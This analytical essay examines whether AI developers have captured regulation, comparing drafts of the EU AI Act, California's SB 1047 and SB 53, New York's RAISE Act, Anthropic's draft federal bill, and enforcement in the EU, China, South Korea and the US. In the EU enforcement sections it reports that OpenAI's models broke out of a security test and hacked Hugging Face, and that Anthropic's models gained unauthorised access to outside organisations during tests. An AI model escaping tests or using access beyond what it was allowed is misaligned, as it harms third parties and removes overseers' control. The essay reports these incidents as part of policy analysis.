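Comparing drafts of a law is the best way to see whether lobbying worked. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would have required every provider of a "foundation model" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and to register its models in an EU database. "Foundation model" was the usual term at the time for a large model that others can build on.

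OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the previous year. In a paper that *Time* magazine later published, the company argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people might put it to high-risk uses. The Parliament's text did not automatically treat such models as high-risk, which was what OpenAI wanted. The documents do not show whether legislators would have decided differently without the lobbying.

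In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Mistral, a French AI start-up, also wanted the law to regulate applications instead of the underlying models. In two interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Another expert described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold.

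The final text, agreed that December, kept binding duties but limited the most demanding ones to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Other providers mainly have to supply documentation and respect copyright, and open-source models below the threshold are exempt from most of the documentation requirements. At the time, outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 and very few other models above the threshold.

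The three governments put their position in writing, so their part in narrowing the law is well established. Mistral's influence on France is a reasonable inference, but it is uncertain because the French government might well have protected a promising national company without being asked. The result also doesn't fit either fear about large developers well, since the company with the most to gain was a small start-up and the heaviest duties fell on its bigger American rivals.

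### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The clearest documented case of a developer changing a bill is California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, and it originally let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm occurred. It would also have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

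In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature offering its support if the bill changed. It wanted the state to penalise developers mainly for harm they actually caused, and to drop the proposed new agency. In August a committee removed the agency and largely limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals. His statement, the letter and the two versions of the bill are direct evidence of the company's influence. Whether that influence counts as capture depends on whether penalties before harm would have served the public better, and people who wanted a strong law disagreed about that.

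Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did many investors and several Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that a law based on model size might miss smaller, equally dangerous models. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should handle this kind of regulation, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified. His explanation doesn't show that the companies' opposition caused the veto.

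Newsom also convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener based SB 53 partly on that report, and the bill was much milder than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 as passed (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act, final text (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations that spent over $100 million on training compute | Same as SB 53 |
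| **Release of a dangerous model** | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| **Harm covered** | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
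| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $140 million to train, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would also have required an independent audit every year. The legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before passing it.

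Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them. Technology companies had opposed compulsory audits in earlier bills, so it is plausible that they influenced the removal of the audit requirement. But no public statement ties the deletion to a particular company's request, whereas Wiener's statement on SB 1047 did make such a link for that bill.

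In August 2025, OpenAI urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a much narrower version, which lets a state office accept certain federal standards in place of the state's own rules for incident reports. OpenAI may have helped bring this about, but a legislator could also support the provision because it saves developers from reporting the same incident twice under equally strict rules.

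### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a bill tougher than SB 53 in June 2025. Technology trade groups and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it for the rest of the year. She signed it in December only after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of the text, which they did in 2026.

The maximum penalties fell by 90%, and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was dropped. Both changes favour the largest developers, but others don't. The law now covers incidents that could harm more than 50 people, rather than at least 100, and creates an office that can make rules. The move from a spending test to a revenue test helps newcomers that have raised a lot of money but sell little, whereas an established firm trying to keep newcomers out would want the opposite.

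Hochul said the changes would give the country's leading technology states a common standard. This benefits companies, which can follow one set of procedures in both states. Her explanation also matches the industry's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the version she signed. The timing and direction of the amendments suggest that lobbying worked, but the public evidence is weaker than for SB 1047, where the sponsor accepted a company's proposals and named the company.

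### Election spending

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the rules. A political committee called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light, national regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

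In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group spent money supporting Bores. People or companies on both sides of the AI industry therefore paid for competing messages to voters in one congressional district.

Meta set up its own committees and put $65 million into them, but later took back $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Announced sums can therefore overstate what a committee spends. Even so, a legislator who expects a well-funded opponent may soften a bill before anyone buys an advertisement. Outsiders would find this almost impossible to detect.

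Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. Rijo (2026) read the 37-page text but could not confirm who wrote it, because it does not name the company (*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The Straits Times reported that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating a draft (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*).

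The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and sets a $500 million revenue threshold for a higher tier. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Commerce Department would be the regulator, but it would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, DC, to stop a model. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

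Under the draft, the court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated research that worsens those risks. The draft would also override state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would remove most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.

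Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and which OpenAI supports. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's version weaker in several respects:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
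| **Stopping a dangerous model** | Commerce may issue an emergency order | Commerce must ask a court, which gives no deference to its judgment |
| **New standards** | Commerce has broad power to make rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe |
| **State laws on frontier AI** | Overridden | Overridden, including state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

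Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. He thought the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

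The draft has also received some qualified praise. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. Hashim says its security rules are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that criticised the draft, liked the access it gives evaluators, according to Exame.

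Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on October 18 that the company had wanted narrow preemption but that its wording was "not precise enough". He said Anthropic would revise this part so that states kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He argued that some members of Congress won't support a safety law unless it also limits state regulation, so a realistic proposal has to deal with that. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard when officials try to stop a model, because officials could abuse that power, but the standard shouldn't be so high that the power is never used. He also promised proposals to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

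Cimino defended the harm threshold by saying that it came directly from California law. The numbers match, but California's SB 53 uses them to define the dangers that a developer must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", whereas SB 53 covers any foreseeable and material risk. A threshold that is reasonable for a disclosure rule can be far too high for an emergency power.

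The draft also marked a change in Anthropic's position. In May 2025 Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). In its June 2026 policy framework, the company said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bores, who argued that the draft failed this test, although Anthropic's allies had spent money to help elect him a few months earlier.

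Developers may have motives besides leniency. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Bullock observed that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit the emergency and rulemaking powers, because a hostile president could most easily turn those against a company he disliked. A court hearing protects developers from selective enforcement, but it also protects careless ones. Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is a serious danger but thinks an emergency order should take effect at once and be argued in court afterwards, since some AI accidents could be irreversible.

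The draft is unusually direct evidence of what one large developer would ask for in private and how that differed from its public statements. It isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it has changed no policy. The company agreed to revise the text only after the leak. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call the tactic unremarkable to anyone who has dealt with lobbyists for the big technology companies.

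### Do strict rules protect the largest developers?

Safety advocates accused Anthropic of weakening the rules, but others had accused it for more than a year of wanting overly strict ones. David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked proposals for a national body to test and approve models before release, comparing such a body to the queue at a motor vehicle office, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks.

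The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators into their offices. Sacks replied that the companies wanted to form a cartel, and he questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had suggested. If the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, he said, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Some people outside the right share this worry. Noah (2026), in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supported regulation but warned against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

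A column in Townhall, a conservative magazine, made the economic argument that an audit costs about the same for any company, so a large one can absorb the cost easily and a start-up can't. Amodei's essay didn't mention liability, which would grow with the harm a company's products cause. Erick Erickson, who published the column, said that Anthropic's Claude model had written nearly all of it, so its factual claims need independent support. But the argument about fixed costs is standard economics and matches Peltzman's examples from medicine and banking.

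Defenders of the rules answer that the duties fall only on the largest companies. This is mostly true of the state laws, because their revenue test exempts smaller developers from the heaviest duties and the million-dollar penalties. The lighter duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which few start-ups can afford.

The burden is heaviest, relative to size, for companies just above the revenue threshold. Suppose that audits, staff and paperwork cost every large developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would avoid nearly all of this cost. Such a law would favour the largest companies over medium-sized rivals, but would also favour start-ups over both.

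The same defence holds for Anthropic's June framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a company training very large models only if it had annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The defence is less clear-cut for the leaked draft. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

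He has a point about the number. On the earlier assumptions, 10^25 operations take about 7 million hours on an H100 chip, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price will probably fall. But crossing the compute threshold only puts a company in the draft's lower tier. The safety plans and paid evaluations are for the biggest developers, so "most of Silicon Valley" would face the main costs only if most of it also met the revenue test.

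Sacks's objection to a queue for approval applies to licensing, but no state law requires a licence, and neither does Anthropic's draft. Under that draft, a developer could release a model unless a court stopped it. His argument is much stronger against a body that must approve each model in advance, because delay hurts small companies most. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the idea. Such a body might shut out newcomers, depending on whether small developers had to use it and how long its process took.

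By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. His reported opposition is evidence against the simplest version of the barrier-to-entry theory, in which strict regulation simply protects rich companies from poor ones. If that were true, Zuckerberg should have welcomed a regulator, since Meta could easily afford the audits.

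Regulatory capture could still take a narrower form, in which the companies with the best models use regulation against a rich competitor that is behind. Townhall suggests that Meta is the most exposed because it has released models that anyone can download, and these compete with products that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for. If regulators could suspend models, Meta would struggle to comply, because it can't recall copies that other people already have. But the disclosure duties states have actually enacted don't prevent a developer from publishing its model, and they apply to Anthropic and OpenAI as much as to Meta.

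## How have the EU, China and South Korea applied their rules?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Within a month it had questioned more than 30 companies, but by early December it had not announced a fine or a formal proceeding against any of them. In China, companies need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, though the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the authorities treat the industry leniently. South Korea has a law with a compute threshold, but its government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

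### The EU's ladder of powers

The AI Office has four main powers over these providers, each more severe than the last. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) matches them to articles of the Act.

| Power | What it allows | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for information** (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | More than 30 companies |
| **Evaluation** (Article 92) | Test a model directly or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary | None |
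| **Corrective measures** (Article 93) | Tell a provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| **Fine** (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Officials can take some of these steps out of order. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider just for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. The AI Office can also start an evaluation after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts, even if the provider's documents are complete. But the office can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

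In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". The Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### The first requests for information

Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI. The company had disclosed in July 2026 that its models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

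Accounts differ on how the Commission found out. Its officials said on July 31 that both companies had told them before going public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In November Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

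The date of the first requests is also in dispute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq gives August 29, which can't be right because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests in a September 1 statement, carried in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), but apparently did not give the date they were sent.

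In the same statement the Commission said there were more than 30 recipients, and Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Many reports therefore describe a single group of more than 30 companies. But Mondaq and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with Virkkunen, apply that figure only to the copyright requests, which covered how companies comply with EU copyright law and what data they used for training. A separate set, sent to developers of the most advanced models, covered how they protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission has not published the number of companies in this second group, which matters most for large developers.

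Mätzler says the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". For some other AI systems the Office supervises, a company can legally ignore a "simple" request, but makers of general-purpose models can be fined for refusing one, up to the same maximum as for breaching their main duties.

### From questions to a possible investigation

On October 9 Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

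The Commission sent both companies more questions on November 6, according to Virkkunen in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that they had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies don't always know what their own agents are doing. It asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

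The replies to the Commission's October requests arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Some outlets had described the October requests as an investigation, though no formal proceeding had begun.

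Four months is too short for the lack of a penalty to be evidence of leniency. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, and Ireland's privacy regulator often took longer. The AI Office is also small. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

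The companies may also have a good legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and these incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the exemption more narrowly. The official said that the Act doesn't apply to a test as such but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face.

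The Act gives some support to both sides. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But that duty falls on providers of models with systemic risk, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The Commission's case would therefore be stronger if the models were already on the market in Europe. If it drops the case, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so because the law was unclear or because the companies are powerful.

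### Which companies get different treatment?

Some differences between companies come from the Act itself, and others depend on the AI Office's discretion.

| Reason for the difference | What the Act provides | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Signing the code of practice** | Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while others must show it another way; the Commission must consider commitments in the code when it sets a fine | How closely to check each group, and how much a signature reduces a fine |
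| **Joining informal talks** | The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a request | Whom to talk to, and whether talks make a request unnecessary |
| **Releasing a model before August 2, 2025** | The provider has until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance | Whether to accept a heavily updated model as the same model |

The code is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced that it would not sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

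In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments. It warned that other providers might face more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials would know less about how they comply. That is a legitimate reason to treat the two groups differently, but it is a concern that companies helped shape the standard that now earns them lighter supervision. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that model providers had better access to the drafters than civil society groups did.

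Signing the code has not protected companies from questions so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed all of it. In her speech on October 9, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico, but the only follow-up questions she has announced went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and may simply have been more serious. To check for favouritism, an outsider would need to know how many incidents each of the four companies had and how serious they were. In November the Commission was still trying to get that information from two of them.

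Informal talks seem to have made more difference. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen also said the safety requests left out some developers because officials were already in close dialogue with them. It makes sense not to demand information that a company has already provided, and an office with 40 safety specialists has to choose which companies to question.

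The practice still carries some risk, partly because large developers can more easily spare lawyers and engineers for months of meetings. An informal conversation leaves less of a record than a formal request, and the Act's specific fine for misleading answers applies to requests, so a company risks less by misleading officials in a meeting. Regular contact also gives officials more opportunity to adopt the industry's outlook, which is how Kwak's cultural capture would begin.

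But cooperating hasn't exempted OpenAI. In May 2026, before the Commission could compel access to any model, OpenAI offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier welcomed the offer and contrasted it with Anthropic, which hadn't yet given access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both companies still received formal requests, and Bloomberg's sources expect both to face proceedings.

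The extra time for older models helps established companies more. The provider of a model released in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while the provider of an equally risky model released that September had to comply from the day of release. A company that entered the market after the cutoff gets no extra time. Legislators wrote this difference into the Act, so the AI Office isn't enforcing selectively by following it. The advantage will shrink as companies replace their old models.

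In an open letter that Uuk describes, several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the Office to be able to check developers' claims, such as those about compute, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. This would also reduce the Office's need to favour companies that volunteer information.

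### Pressure from Washington

The US government has an interest in these cases because most large developers are American. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules that burden American companies. Two months later Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code of practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges and its advertising practices. The US trade representative responded by threatening to retaliate against European companies, naming Mistral among others. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

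The clearest sign that such pressure affected an EU decision comes from an antitrust case against Google. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had postponed a fine over Google's advertising business after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. At the time the EU was waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion four days after the original date. The report relied on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, it shows that trade politics delayed the decision, but not that they changed the amount of the fine.

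Other decisions went against Washington's wishes. The EU published the code three months after the American letter, with its safety chapter in place. In January 2026, weeks after the threats over the X fine, the Commission opened an investigation into how X handled the risks of Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Euronews (2026). Seven months later it sent its first requests under the AI Act to companies in the United States and elsewhere.

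It is harder to judge how much American pressure influenced the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Financial Times had reported American pressure for changes of this kind. But in July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late. American pressure may have helped, but the delay would have had strong support without it. Lawfare points out that the Omnibus did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, the powers that American developers have most reason to fear.

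Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better test. Bloomberg warned that they could worsen tensions with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In November Trump's party lost control of both houses of Congress, and the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weaker president would make a global agreement on AI easier to reach. The Commission may have waited for the election before moving against the two companies, but it may equally have been waiting for their replies, which came only on November 24.

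No public evidence shows that American pressure has changed an AI Office decision. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Office has made few decisions and the public would not know if it had quietly decided not to open a case.

### China's review before release

China's rules don't depend on training compute. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and a company's obligations depend partly on whether its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't cover a company that trains an enormous model only for its own research.

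A covered service needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company first tests its own model and training data. It then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, whose staff may test the model themselves before passing the case to Beijing. An app that only connects to a model with an existing filing usually needs just a simpler local registration. Officials call the main procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch the service to the public until the regulator has accepted the filing.

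A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, ranging from content that challenges the political system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Company staff must put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. With the minimum sample of 300, it fails this last test if it refuses more than 15. The limit stops companies from passing with a model that declines to discuss anything sensitive.

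Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks outsiders have paid too much attention to how restrictive China's AI rules look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2024, she argues that the rules give the public little protection and that the government uses them mainly to show companies and local officials that it wants the industry to grow. In her view, the authorities are lenient on purpose. This may give Chinese developers a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but it also increases the risk of accidents because regulation lags behind the technology.

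China's regulator relaxed its 2023 measures on generative AI between the draft and the final version. The April draft would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. It also set out specific fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version in July required only effective steps to improve data quality. It dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines, and it exempted research that companies don't offer to the public. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, so its review hasn't prevented Chinese companies from launching products.

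There is also evidence against her. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba on politically sensitive topics. An employee of one AI company said the company failed its first attempt for unclear reasons and that the process took months. The regulator said it acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. It doesn't regularly publish how many filings it rejects, so the 302 acceptances don't show how lenient the review is.

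The most plausible way to reconcile the two sets of evidence seems to be that the authorities are strict about political content and more relaxed about other harms. This reading would narrow Zhang's argument without refuting it. It also makes "capture" a doubtful description. Chinese companies and scholars criticised the April draft, but the government had its own reasons to soften it, above all technological competition with the United States. A state that favours an industry for strategic purposes may leave the public as exposed as a captured regulator would, even if no company influenced it.

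Lenient treatment in China can also end suddenly. Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) describes how regulators tolerated the rapid growth of the country's internet companies for years and then cracked down on them. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, less than six months after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. The authority had a legal case based on Alibaba's conduct towards merchants, but that conduct was hardly new. Officials with wide discretion to overlook violations can also use it to punish a company that has fallen out of favour.

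The review also protects Chinese developers from foreign competition. In November 2024 a senior official at the internet regulator told the Financial Times that foreign companies would face a long and difficult process to offer their own models, and would do better to work with Chinese partners. Stigler described this kind of entry barrier, although the government would probably have created it to control information even without any lobbying by Chinese companies.

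### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It places extra safety duties on developers of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the American states' laws. Under the government's criteria, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT therefore has more room for judgment than an American attorney general, who can rely on a fixed number. According to press reports, no Korean model qualified when the act took effect.

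A developer that does qualify must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The act also covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of several size thresholds, such as annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) or an average of 1 million daily users in Korea. This requirement can easily apply to the largest American developers but not to most foreign start-ups.

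The act's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.004% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in yearly sales. The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting its safety duties only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem or stop the violation.

The ministry has put even these fines on hold for a grace period of at least a year, so it won't impose any before late January 2027. It also said that during this time it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious human rights violations. The act doesn't provide for this pause, so the ministry is using its enforcement discretion, but it announced the pause openly and applied it to every company.

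The ministry said that companies needed time to prepare, which was probably true of small ones. Startup Alliance, a group that supports new companies, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the act took effect and found that only 2% had a proper compliance plan. The argument is weaker for companies like Google or OpenAI, which already have staff working on similar rules in Europe and California. The ministry could have limited the pause to small companies. For large developers, the limit on investigations is worth more than the pause in fines, because a $20,000 fine would barely affect them, whereas an investigation could lead to an order to change or suspend a service.

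## How have US authorities treated the large developers?

The United States has no federal law that places special duties on large AI developers, so federal officials have relied on older laws and informal pressure. In June 2026 they restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, then lifted the restrictions within weeks. Anthropic had to withdraw two models it had already released, while OpenAI only had to stagger a launch. Officials had some real grounds for concern about security. But people in or close to the administration had also attacked Anthropic in public, and the documents that might show whether security or hostility to the company mattered more are secret. There appears to be no publicly reported case under California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

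### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

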